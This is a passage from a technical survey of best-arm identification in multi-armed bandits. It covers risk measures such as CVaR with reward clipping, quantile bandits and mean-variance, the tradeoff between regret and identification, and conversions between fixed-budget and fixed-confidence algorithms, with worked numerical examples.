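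To fix this, the learner in the 2019 paper clips the rewards, replacing every reward below −b with −b and every reward above b with b, and then computes the sample CVaR as usual. One reward can now move the estimate by at most 2b/(αn).

Clipping introduces a bias, because it hides the part of each loss beyond b. The bias in CVaR is at most M/(α·b^(p − 1)) once b exceeds the size of the VaR. For estimating a mean, the usual method sets extreme rewards to zero instead, but that would turn the worst disasters into harmless outcomes. Clipping leaves them at the bottom of the list and leaves the quantile where it was. If b is large enough to keep the bias below x/2, then

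P(the estimate is off by x or more) ≤ 6·exp(−nαx²/(48b²)).

A learner who doesn't know M cannot tell how large b must be, so Kagrecha and colleagues let the limit grow with the number of pulls, setting b = n^q with q between 0 and 1/2. The bias then goes to zero for every arm that meets the assumption. The exponent contains n/b² = n^(1 − 2q), so the error bound still falls quickly, though more slowly than an exponential in n.

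For the arm whose losses exceed x with probability 1/x², a clipping limit of b gives a bias of 20/b. At q = 0.3 the limit is 7.9 after 1,000 pulls, and the estimate is around −6.4 instead of −8.9. After a million pulls the limit is 63 and the bias is 0.3. Clipping has little effect on arms A, B and C in the run above, because the limit is already 7.3 after 750 pulls. After only 100 pulls it would be 4.0, and C's payment of −5 would count as −4. The limit also doesn't adjust to the units of the rewards, so the results depend on whether the learner records them in dollars or in thousands of dollars.

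If the learner scores arms by CVaR alone and pulls all of them equally often, the probability of naming a wrong arm is at most

6K·exp(−(T/K)^(1 − 2q)·αΔ²/768),

where Δ is the smallest gap, provided each arm gets more than about (8M/(αΔ))^(1/(q(p − 1))) pulls. Successive rejects has a bound of the same form, with a term for each gap. A small q improves the exponent but raises the number of pulls at which the guarantee begins. With p = 2 and M = 3, which A, B and C satisfy, it begins at about 760 million pulls per arm for q = 0.3 and at more than 10²⁶ for q = 0.1.

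A learner who knows p, M and Δ can fix the limit in advance at (8M/(αΔ))^(1/(p − 1)), which is 462 for these arms. The error bound then falls like exp(−γT) for a constant γ and holds from the first pull. Pushing the bound below 5% takes about 18 billion pulls per arm with that knowledge and about 2 trillion without it at q = 0.3. The run above needed about a thousand. Kagrecha and colleagues concede that their bounds are rather loose, so the difference between T^(1 − 2q) and T in the exponents is more informative than these pull counts.

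Their experiments used ten arms at α = 5%, with 50,000 runs for each budget. Five arms had losses with a power-law tail (Pareto, shape 3) and five had exponential losses. One Pareto arm had a mean loss of 0.9, and every other arm had a mean loss of 1. Successive rejects with a growing limit picked the wrong arm almost exactly as often as a version that was given p = 2, M = 2 and the gap. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second version's formula sets its limit at 640. Losses that large occur about once in a billion pulls, so the second version was in effect using the plain sample CVaR.

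A further test, on the mean, was harder. It compared a Pareto arm with shape 1.9 and mean loss 1.0 to an exponential arm with mean loss 0.9. Discarding large losses made the Pareto arm look better than it was. Errors were clearly more frequent when the cutoff for discarding losses grew like n^0.4 or n^0.5, and the difference disappeared at n^0.7.

### When the assumed tail is wrong

In their 2020 follow-up, Kagrecha and colleagues object to algorithms that rely on M because, in practice, M is itself estimated from limited data. They call an algorithm statistically robust if its error probability goes to zero on every problem in which some moment above the first is finite. They prove that no robust algorithm can have an exponentially falling error probability on a two-arm problem whose best arm has a power-law loss tail.

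Suppose the arm whose losses exceed x with probability 1/x² is the best, by a gap of less than 1. In a rival problem, its losses are 25,000 times as likely to exceed a million, though still with probability only one in 40 million. That lowers the arm's CVaR by 1, so the other arm is now best. A robust learner must name the other arm whenever its samples look as if they came from the rival problem. In the true problem, n pulls look that way with probability about exp(−n·KL), where KL is the divergence of the rival distribution from the true one, here 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. Raising the threshold from a million to a billion lowers the divergence to 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the same change in CVaR. The error probability therefore falls more slowly than exp(−γT) for every γ above 0.

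With fixed confidence, a learner without a bound on the tails could not stop even when the arms were normal. With a fixed budget, lacking that bound hurts only on heavy-tailed arms, because a normal arm almost never produces an enormous loss. For light-tailed arms, the plain sample CVaR is robust and its error falls exponentially.

By the same theorem, a learner tuned to a particular p and M can have an exponentially falling error on every problem that fits them, including heavy-tailed ones, but it must then fail on some problem that doesn't. Suppose a learner clips rewards at a fixed limit of 20. One arm always pays −1, and another pays 0 except for a loss of 1,000 once in a thousand pulls. At α = 5%, the first arm's CVaR is −1 and the second's is −20, but clipping changes the second's to −0.4. The learner therefore picks the second arm, however many pulls it makes. If the limit were n^0.3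 instead, the learner would correct the mistake after about 460,000 pulls of each arm.

As a compromise, Kagrecha and colleagues suggest setting the limit to the value implied by the assumed parameters plus a slowly growing function of T. If the assumptions are right, the guarantee holds almost immediately, and if they are wrong, it holds once the added term is large enough. They also propose an alternative to clipping, in which the learner divides an arm's rewards into bins, computes the sample CVaR of each bin and takes the median, so that one extreme loss distorts only one bin's estimate. Letting the bins grow like n^q gives an error bound of similar form.

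The experiments, again with ten arms, α = 5% and 50,000 runs, compared the three estimates in successive rejects, with q = 0.3.

| Loss distributions | CVaR of the best arm | CVaR of the others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | −2.85 | −3.00 | plain and clipped estimates about equal, median of bins worse |
| Power law (Lomax, shape 2) | −2.55 | −3.00 | plain estimate clearly worse than the other two |

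The bins do badly on the exponential arms partly because they are too small for α = 5%. With 10,000 pulls, each bin holds about 16 rewards, so its estimate is just its worst reward.

A third test compared a tuned learner with one whose parameters were slightly off. Five arms had power-law losses and a CVaR of −3.00. The other five, including the best arm at −2.55, had exponential losses. The tuned learner used p = 1.9, M = 0.057 and a gap of 0.45. The other used p = 2, M = 0.05 and a gap of 0.6, and it made far more errors because these small changes halve the clipping limit, from 13.1 to 6.7. Clipping at 6.7 raises the CVaR of the power-law arms to about −2.60, only 0.05 from the best arm. A learner with the same wrong parameters and a limit that also grew by T^0.3 did nearly as well as the tuned one.

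The first set of parameters is invalid, although Kagrecha and colleagues describe it as valid. The power-law arms have E[|X|^1.9] of about 2.7, which would put the formula's limit near 1,000. The tuned learner did well because its limit happened to suit the problem, so the test supports the warning about sensitivity even more than they intended.

Clipping always makes the arm with the heavier tail look better than it is. In two further tests with a weighted sum of mean and CVaR, a slowly growing clipping limit helped when the best arm had the heaviest losses and hurt when it had lighter ones. A learner who doesn't know which case applies has no sure way to choose q.

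### Quantiles

A quantile does not need clipping, because one extreme reward cannot move it far, but it can still jump, as arm C's does. If the learner in the first example ranks A, B and C by VaR at 5%, C is the best arm. But in about 8.5% of runs, C's sample VaR after 750 pulls is −5 instead of 1.2, and the learner drops C for good. Counting the second phase, it names the wrong arm in about one run in ten. Pulling each arm 1,000 times would lower the error rate to about 7%, because the best arm is also the one most likely to have a very low sample VaR early on. At T = 12,000, the error rate of successive rejects falls to about 0.4%.

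Zhang and Ong (2020), in *Quantile Bandits for Best Arms Identification*, extend the method to finding the m arms with the highest quantiles. Their algorithm, Q-SAR, keeps the phase lengths above but can accept arms as well as reject them. After each phase, the learner sorts the remaining arms by sample quantile. If it still has l places to fill, it compares the gap between the top arm and arm l + 1 with the gap between arm l and the bottom arm. If the first gap is larger, it accepts the top arm, and otherwise it rejects the bottom arm. This settles the clearest case and leaves the remaining pulls for arms near the boundary between arms l and l + 1. With m = 1, the learner only rejects arms, so Q-SAR reduces to successive rejects with quantiles.

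Earlier sections bounded quantile errors by shifting the level α up or down. Zhang and Ong instead bound the error in the quantile itself, which requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. The hazard rate at x is the density at x divided by the probability of a reward above x. For a lifespan, it is the risk of dying now for someone who has reached age x. Zhang and Ong assume that rewards are continuous and never negative, and that the hazard rate never decreases and stays above some L > 0. Exponential rewards and the absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 satisfy these assumptions, but power-law rewards and A, B and C do not.

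With n rewards and k = n(1 − α), rounded down, each of these holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−γ):

sample quantile − true quantile < √(4γ/k)/L + 2γ/(kL) + w

true quantile − sample quantile < √(4γ(n − k + 1))/((k − 1)L) + w

Here w comes from the bias of the sample quantile and shrinks like 1/n. The two sides differ because the rewards are bounded below by zero but unbounded above. For exponential rewards with mean 1, the 5% quantile is 0.051. After 1,000 pulls and with γ = 3, the bounds without w are 0.119 above and 0.026 below, whereas the standard error is 0.007. The upper bound is wide because, unlike the lower bound, it does not shrink as α decreases.

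The resulting bound on the error probability is

2K²·exp(−(T − K)/(cH)),

where H is roughly the largest value of j/(L²·Δⱼ²), with Δⱼ the j-th smallest gap, times a constant that is about 150 at α = 5% and 770 at the median. This has the same form as for the mean, and Zhang and Ong leave a matching lower bound for later. The gap is now a difference between rewards, not a difference in probability. The hazard-rate assumption makes this possible by excluding arms like C.

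They tested Q-SAR on artificial problems over 5,000 runs, choosing 1 or 5 arms from a set of 21 or 25. In one problem, the arms with the highest median (3.50, against 2.76 for the next highest) did not have the highest mean. Q-SAR made the fewest errors among the quantile methods, tying with successive rejects when choosing one arm. In the other problem, the mean and the 80% quantile were highest for the same arms, but the gap was 1.21 for the quantile and 0.40 for the mean. The quantile methods made fewer errors than those based on the mean. The 80% quantile is about twice as noisy to estimate here, which offsets part of the advantage of its wider gap. By a rough calculation, the quantile needs a little under half as many pulls as the mean.

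A third test compared strategies for distributing influenza vaccine. The reward was the share of people without symptoms after a simulated 180-day epidemic, and the learner ranked strategies by the median. Some simulated epidemics died out on their own, which produced rewards near 1 under every strategy and broke the hazard-rate assumption. With budgets of 1,000 to 4,000 simulations, Q-SAR still did best at finding the top three strategies. None of the experiments used a quantile below the median, so they provide little evidence about performance at the 5% level.

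### Mean-variance and risk limits

Tran-Thanh and Yu (2014), in *Functional Bandits*, give a fixed-budget guarantee for mean-variance. Their algorithm, Batch Elimination, pulls each remaining arm the same number of times in every round and may drop several arms at once. With K = 3, T = 3,000 and one arm dropped per round, each round adds 600 pulls per arm. For rewards in an interval of length R, after N pulls of each arm, an arm with gap Δ looks at least as good as the best one with probability at most

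2·exp(−NΔ²/(8ρ²R²)) + 2·exp(−(N − 1)²Δ²/(8NR⁴)).

The first term allows for errors in the mean and the second for errors in the variance. The error probability of the whole algorithm therefore falls exponentially in T. Tran-Thanh and Yu's final formula omits a factor in the second exponent, the number of arms in play summed over the rounds, so the bound it gives is too small. For A, B and C at ρ = 1, with rewards confined to an interval of length 10, the corrected bound takes about 4.7 million pulls to drop below 5%. Tran-Thanh and Yu report no experiments and no lower bound. They also cover VaR, but with an error bound that falls only like 1/T. Q-SAR beat Batch Elimination, among other methods.

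Other fixed-budget work on variance has different goals. RAMGapE looks for a whole Pareto set, and *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) studies arms with unequal variances but still aims to find the arm with the highest mean.

Faizal and Nair (2022), in *Constrained Pure Exploration Multi-Armed Bandits with a Fixed Budget*, adapt successive rejects to find the arm with the best mean among those within a risk limit. Their algorithm computes a gap for each pair of arms that combines the difference in means with the distances from the limit, and drops the arm with the largest gap. Checking the limit first and comparing means afterwards can be far from optimal, as with fixed confidence. At the end, the algorithm also reports whether any arm meets the limit. The error probability falls exponentially in T, provided that the estimates of the mean and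 of the risk have light-tailed errors.

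## Whether one algorithm can keep regret low and identify the best arm

Successive rejects uses its whole budget to find the best arm, while a regret-minimising algorithm pulls inferior arms as rarely as it can. Some applications need both. *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification* (Zhong, Cheung and Tan, 2021) describes a drug company that can run 1,000 tests on ten candidate vaccines and wants to find the best one while sparing participants the bad ones. The two goals conflict because a learner with low regret collects little evidence about the arms that look worse.

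### Why low regret leads to more wrong answers

Suppose two arms are normal with σ = 1 and means 0.2 apart. A learner whose regret matches the Lai–Robbins bound pulls the worse arm about 50·log T times. Now consider a second problem in which that arm's mean is 0.4 higher, so that it is the better arm by 0.2. If its rewards happen to look like those of the first problem, the learner stops after about 50·log T pulls and names the other arm. Each pull supplies 0.4²/2 = 0.08 of evidence against this confusion, so the probability of such a run is about

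exp(−0.08 × 50·log T) = T^(−4).

As the arm's lead in the second problem shrinks below 0.2, the probability of the confusion rises towards 1/T.

A learner that pulls both arms equally often picks the wrong arm with probability of about exp(−0.005·T). This probability drops below T^(−4) after roughly 7,000 rounds and then falls far faster. However, the learner's regret grows by 0.1 per round.

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, proved the general result. They judge the final answer by its simple regret, which is the gap of the arm the learner names. For fixed arms, its average falls at the same rate as the error probability. Their theorem concerns arms that pay 0 or 1, and a learner whose regret is at most a constant times ε(T) on every such problem. For any three or more arms with different probabilities of paying 1, none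 of them certain to pay, the arms can appear in an order for which

average simple regret ≥ (Δ/2)·exp(−D·ε(T)),

where Δ is the smallest gap and D depends on the arms. The order matters because a learner who always names the first arm is right whenever the best arm comes first. If ε(T) = log T, the right-hand side is a power of T.

The proof uses runs in which the best and worst arms have both returned only zeros. The learner cannot tell the two arms apart, so in at least one of the two ways of arranging them it names the best arm at most half the time. Such runs are fairly common because a learner with low regret pulls an arm that returns only zeros at most about log T times, since more pulls would add too much regret if the arm always returned zero. An arm that returns 1 with probability μ produces k zeros in a row with probability (1 − μ)^k, which is a negative power of T when k is proportional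 to log T.

Low regret still gives some guarantee about the arm the learner finally names. If the learner names each arm with probability equal to that arm's share of the pulls, the average simple regret equals the regret divided by T. A wider confidence interval can give a stronger guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the margin is √(a·log t/Nᵢ) with a above 1, and the learner names the arm it has pulled most, its simple regret is at most of order T^(−2(a − 1)) for large T. Raising a from 2 to 3 improves this rate from T^(−2) to T^(−4) but increases the main term of the regret bound by half.

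The conflict appears only over long horizons. With many arms and a moderate T, uniform sampling spends most of its pulls on clearly bad arms, and a confidence-bound rule can pick a better arm. Bubeck and colleagues found this in simulations with 20 arms. They did not see uniform sampling overtake the confidence-bound rule at the horizons they plotted, because the simple regret becomes too small to measure before that happens.

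### The frontier between the two goals

Zhong and colleagues calculate how much regret a given error probability requires. Suppose the arms have variance at most V and gaps of at least Δ. If an algorithm errs with probability at most exp(−φ)/4 on every such problem, then on some problem its regret is at least

φ·(K − 1)·V/(2Δ).

The bound comes from the same pair of problems as above. To keep the error that low in both, the learner must collect evidence of at least φ about every inferior arm. Each pull of an inferior arm supplies 2Δ²/V of evidence and adds Δ to the regret. An error probability that falls exponentially in T therefore requires regret proportional to T, and with regret of order log T the error probability can fall no faster than a power of T.

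The simplest way to move along this frontier is to pull each arm m times and then commit to the one with the better average. The table shows the results for the two arms above over 10,000 rounds.

| Pulls of each arm before committing | Regret | Probability of naming the wrong arm | Lower bound on regret at that probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 460 | 94 | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 13 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 28 |
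| 2,000 | 400 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 54 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 130 |

The regret is seven to eight times the lower bound throughout, so the bound gives the right shape but not the right constant.

Zhong and colleagues' algorithm, BoBW-lil'UCB, is a confidence-bound rule in which a smaller parameter γ widens the intervals and increases exploration. The regret is of order Σᵢ log(1/γ)/Δᵢ when γ is small enough, and the error probability is roughly K·γ if the horizon is long enough for the intervals to separate the arms. Setting γ = (log T)/T gives regret of order log T. The smallest permitted γ falls exponentially in T and gives an exponentially small error, but calculating it requires the gaps, which the learner doesn't know. The regret matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithmic terms when all inferior arms have the same gap.

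In experiments on artificial arms, film ratings and cancer-drug data, BoBW-lil'UCB needed fewer pulls and had lower regret than UCB_α, a fixed-confidence method. Both had error rates below 1%. The setup gave BoBW-lil'UCB an advantage, because the experimenters chose its horizon, whereas UCB_α had to determine when to stop.

*Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) describes a similar frontier between regret and experiment length for a learner who can stop early. The policies on this frontier minimise c times the length plus the regret for different values of c, with the lowest regret when c is near 0 and the shortest experiment when c is very large.

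### Tsallis-INF as an identification method

Some regret-minimisation algorithms must handle rewards chosen by an adversary as well as random rewards. Tsallis-INF achieves regret of the best possible order in both cases, without advance information about which one applies. Zhan, Han and Zhang (2026), in *Does 1/2-Tsallis-INF Also Work Well for Best-Arm Identification?*, study how well it identifies the best arm when rewards are random.

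The algorithm works with losses between 0 and 1. After each pull, the learner divides the loss by the probability with which it chose that arm and adds the result to the arm's running total. The division makes up for the rounds in which the learner didn't pull the arm, so each total is correct on average. In round t, the learner draws an arm from the probabilities p that minimise

(a/√t)·Σᵢ pᵢ·Lᵢ − 4·Σᵢ √pᵢ,

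where Lᵢ is the running total and a is a constant between 0 and 1. With two arms, the worse arm's total is typically ahead by about Δt, and its probability is then about 4/(a²Δ²t). The learner therefore pulls it about (4/(a²Δ²))·log T times.

At the end, the learner names the arm with the smallest total. The error probability falls at least as fast as T^(−q) for any q below 2 − a²μ/4, where μ is the best arm's mean loss, but no faster than about T^(−2). The upper bound becomes useful only after a number of rounds proportional to K³·(log K)²/Δ⁴. For K = 10 arms and a gap of Δ = 0.1, this expression is about 53 million, before constants.

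The usual error bounds do not apply because a single pull can change the totals too much. Dividing a loss by 4/(a²Δ²t) gives a number proportional to t, as large as the difference between the two totals. The same effect explains the power of 2. When another arm wrongly has the better total, the learner rarely pulls the best arm, and when it does, the division makes that arm look even worse. The proof of the lower bound shows that a mistake can last about B times as long with a probability of about 1/B², for any large B.

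Lowering a makes the learner explore more, but the power never improves beyond 2, whereas wider intervals keep improving the power of an ordinary confidence-bound rule. The limit of 2 applies when the learner names the arm with the smallest running total. Zhan and colleagues do not analyse whether using ordinary averages of the same rewards would give a better answer.

Regret guarantees that cover both random and adversarial rewards have no counterpart in best-arm identification. In *Best of both worlds*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2018) prove that no learner can in general identify the best arm at the optimal rate in both settings. An adversary can give an arm low rewards in the first half of the run and raise them in the second, so that its total ends close to that of the best rival arm. A learner that rarely pulled the arm early on then can't tell which of the two has the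 higher total. Pulling arms uniformly at random is optimal against an adversary up to constants, but it wastes pulls when the rewards are random.

### Which steps depend on the mean

These results all rank arms by their average, but the main argument has three steps, and most of them hold for other risk measures.

The first step is that after N pulls of an arm, the probability of confusing two problems is about exp(−N·KL). The KL term depends only on the reward distributions, so this step holds for any risk measure under which the two problems have different best arms.

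The second step is that low regret means few pulls of inferior arms. This holds for arm regret under every measure, because each wrong pull adds that arm's gap. It also holds for path regret when each wrong pull adds a fixed positive amount, which is about Δ + Γ² for mean-variance. It fails when a mixture of arms is best. Under the Gini deviation, arms that return 1 with probabilities 0.1 and 0.8 score 0.09 and 0.16, but the best policy gives 3/7 of the pulls to the first and 4/7 to the second. A learner who follows this policy samples both arms heavily and can also identify the better single arm with exponentially small error probability, so the two goals no longer conflict.

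The third step is that sampling all arms equally often has an exponentially small error. This holds for VaR whenever the gap in probability is positive, and for mean-variance and CVaR when rewards are bounded. With heavy tails, the error of the plain sample CVaR falls only as a power of T, so equal sampling loses much of its advantage. Clipping at a slowly growing limit restores most of it.

The argument by Bubeck and colleagues is more general than their proof, which relies on an arm looking bad when it returns only zeros. Under mean-variance with ρ = 0, such an arm has the best possible score, 0, so the proof would have to use a different unlucky run.

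### Path regret under mean-variance

For fixed arms, a learner with path regret of order log T faces the same conflict as in the ordinary problem. The position changes if the learner only wants the best worst-case order, T^(2/3). ExpExp reaches that order by exploring for about T^(2/3) pulls and then committing, as does MV-DSEE when its exploration comes first. The following bound is a derivation from the results of Sani and colleagues, not a published theorem. For rewards between 0 and 1, each estimated mean-variance is within Δ/2 of the true one except with a probability of order exp(−nΔ²/(2(5 + ρ)²)) after n pulls. With T^(2/3)/K pulls of each arm, the probability of naming the wrong arm is therefore at most of order

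K·exp(−c·T^(2/3)·Δ²), with c = 1/(2K(5 + ρ)²).

ExpExp's error probability falls faster than any power of T. For arms A and B at ρ = 1 and a horizon of 100,000, ExpExp explores each arm 371 times. Its path regret is about 250, and its error probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹² by a normal approximation. An algorithm that matched the logarithmic lower bound would pull A about 98 times and have a regret of about 67.

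A learner who ranks arms by the mean can also make extra pulls to identify the best arm. Its best worst-case regret is of order √T, so it can make only about √T extra pulls without raising that order, and its error probability then falls like exp(−c·√T·Δ²).

The advantage reverses when the gap is very small. Over a million rounds, an exploration phase of T^(2/3) pulls cannot separate arms whose gap is below about T^(−1/3), or 0.01, while sampling all arms equally can separate gaps of about T^(−1/2), or 0.001. A confidence-bound rule can also separate gaps that small in the ordinary problem, but under path regret each wrong pull adds Γ², so the rule would incur too much regret. The conflict is therefore milder when the gap stays fixed as T grows, but more severe when the arms are nearly tied.

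### Fixed budget against fixed confidence

The two identification goals are closer to each other than either is to regret, but a fixed budget has a difficulty of its own. Carpentier and Locatelli's lower bound, in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, says that for large enough budgets every learner errs on some problem with probability at least

(1/6)·exp(−400·T/(H·log K)),

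where H is the sum of 1/Δ² over the inferior arms. Earlier work had led researchers to expect exp(−T/H), up to constants. The difference matters because log K is inside the exponent. With 20 arms and T/H = 30, the expected formula gives about 10⁻¹³, and the one with log K gives 5 × 10⁻⁵.

The proof uses K similar problems of different difficulty. In the base problem, arm 1 has mean 1/2 and every other arm k has mean 1/2 − d_k. Problem k raises the mean of arm k to 1/2 + d_k, which makes it the best arm. To achieve an error probability of exp(−T/H_k) in problem k, where H_k is the difficulty of that problem, the learner must pull arm k about T/(8·d_k²·H_k) times even when it looks inferior. If d_k grows in proportion to k, this number is roughly proportional to T/k, so the pulls required over all arms add up to order T·log K, which exceeds the budget T when K is large. A fixed-confidence learner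 avoids this conflict because it can keep sampling when the arms turn out to be hard to separate.

Successive rejects matches this lower bound up to the constant, but the best constant for each problem is a separate question. Someone who knew the arms could fix the ideal shares of pulls in advance, and Garivier and Kaufmann conjectured that no sensible algorithm can beat the resulting rate. Wang, Tzeng and Proutiere (2023), in *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, report that no single algorithm can achieve that rate on all problems. Their algorithm, Continuous Rejects, can drop an arm in any round and has a better proved rate than successive rejects. Balagopalan and colleagues describe a stronger negative result by Degenne, that no single algorithm can have the best constant on every problem with two arms that pay 0 or 1, or on every problem with a given, large enough number of normal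 arms. The question remains open for small numbers of normal arms greater than two.

### Converting one kind of algorithm into the other

Balagopalan and colleagues show that a fixed budget is no harder than fixed confidence, up to logarithmic factors, using a conversion called FC2FB. It starts from a fixed-confidence algorithm that, with probability at least 1 − δ, stops within A·log(1/δ) + C pulls. If the learner knew A and C, it could choose the δ that makes this bound equal to the budget. The algorithm would then have at most a δ probability of stopping with a wrong answer, and at most a δ probability of not stopping within the budget.

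Since A and C are unknown, FC2FB tries many values of δ. It divides the budget T into about log₂(T/Q) equal stages, where the user chooses Q. The first stage uses an extremely small δ, and each later stage uses the square root of the previous δ. The learner cuts off any stage that exceeds its share of the budget and returns the arm chosen by the first stage that stops by itself. An early stage rarely stops with a wrong answer because its δ is tiny. The first stage with enough pulls for its δ will probably stop, and the total error probability is at most three times the δ of that stage.

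The logarithmic factors can be large. Suppose A = 50, C = 0, T = 10,000 and Q = 1, and the last stage uses δ = 1/e. FC2FB runs 13 stages of 769 pulls, and the first stage with a guarantee has δ = e^(−8), so the error bound is about 0.1%. A learner who knew A could have used δ = e^(−200). With Q = 100 there are six stages, and the bound improves to 3·e^(−32). Part of the loss occurs because the stages don't share samples. In simulations with 32 normal arms of known variance, FC2FB still made fewer errors than two versions of sequential halving, another elimination method, at every budget except the smallest, 1,000 pulls.

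A fixed-confidence algorithm with a guarantee at only one error level is also enough, provided that level is below about 9%. The learner runs many copies of the algorithm in parallel, waits for half of them to stop and takes a vote. The error falls exponentially with the number of copies.

Balagopalan and colleagues define the best arm by its mean, but their conversion also applies to risk measures, because the proof needs only a correct answer and the two probability guarantees. For VaR, the elimination algorithm SEQ has both guarantees when the quantile gaps are positive. After conversion, its error probability falls exponentially in T, up to a logarithmic factor, at a rate set by the gaps in probability. Unlike the bound for Q-SAR, this bound needs no assumption about the hazard rate, so it covers arm C. The converted algorithm would be of little practical use on arms A, B and C, because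 SEQ needs nearly 300,000 pulls at δ = 5%, whereas successive rejects had an error rate of about 0.4% with 12,000.

For CVaR, the conversion works for elimination algorithms with valid confidence intervals, such as those for bounded rewards. It does not yet cover Track-and-Stop, whose bound on the number of pulls holds only as δ goes to 0. Balagopalan and colleagues leave that analysis open.

If the learner has no bound on the tails, there is no fixed-confidence CVaR algorithm to convert, because none can guarantee its answer and stop after a finite expected number of pulls. Successive rejects works without such a bound when the arms have light tails, so the fixed-budget problem is strictly easier in this case.
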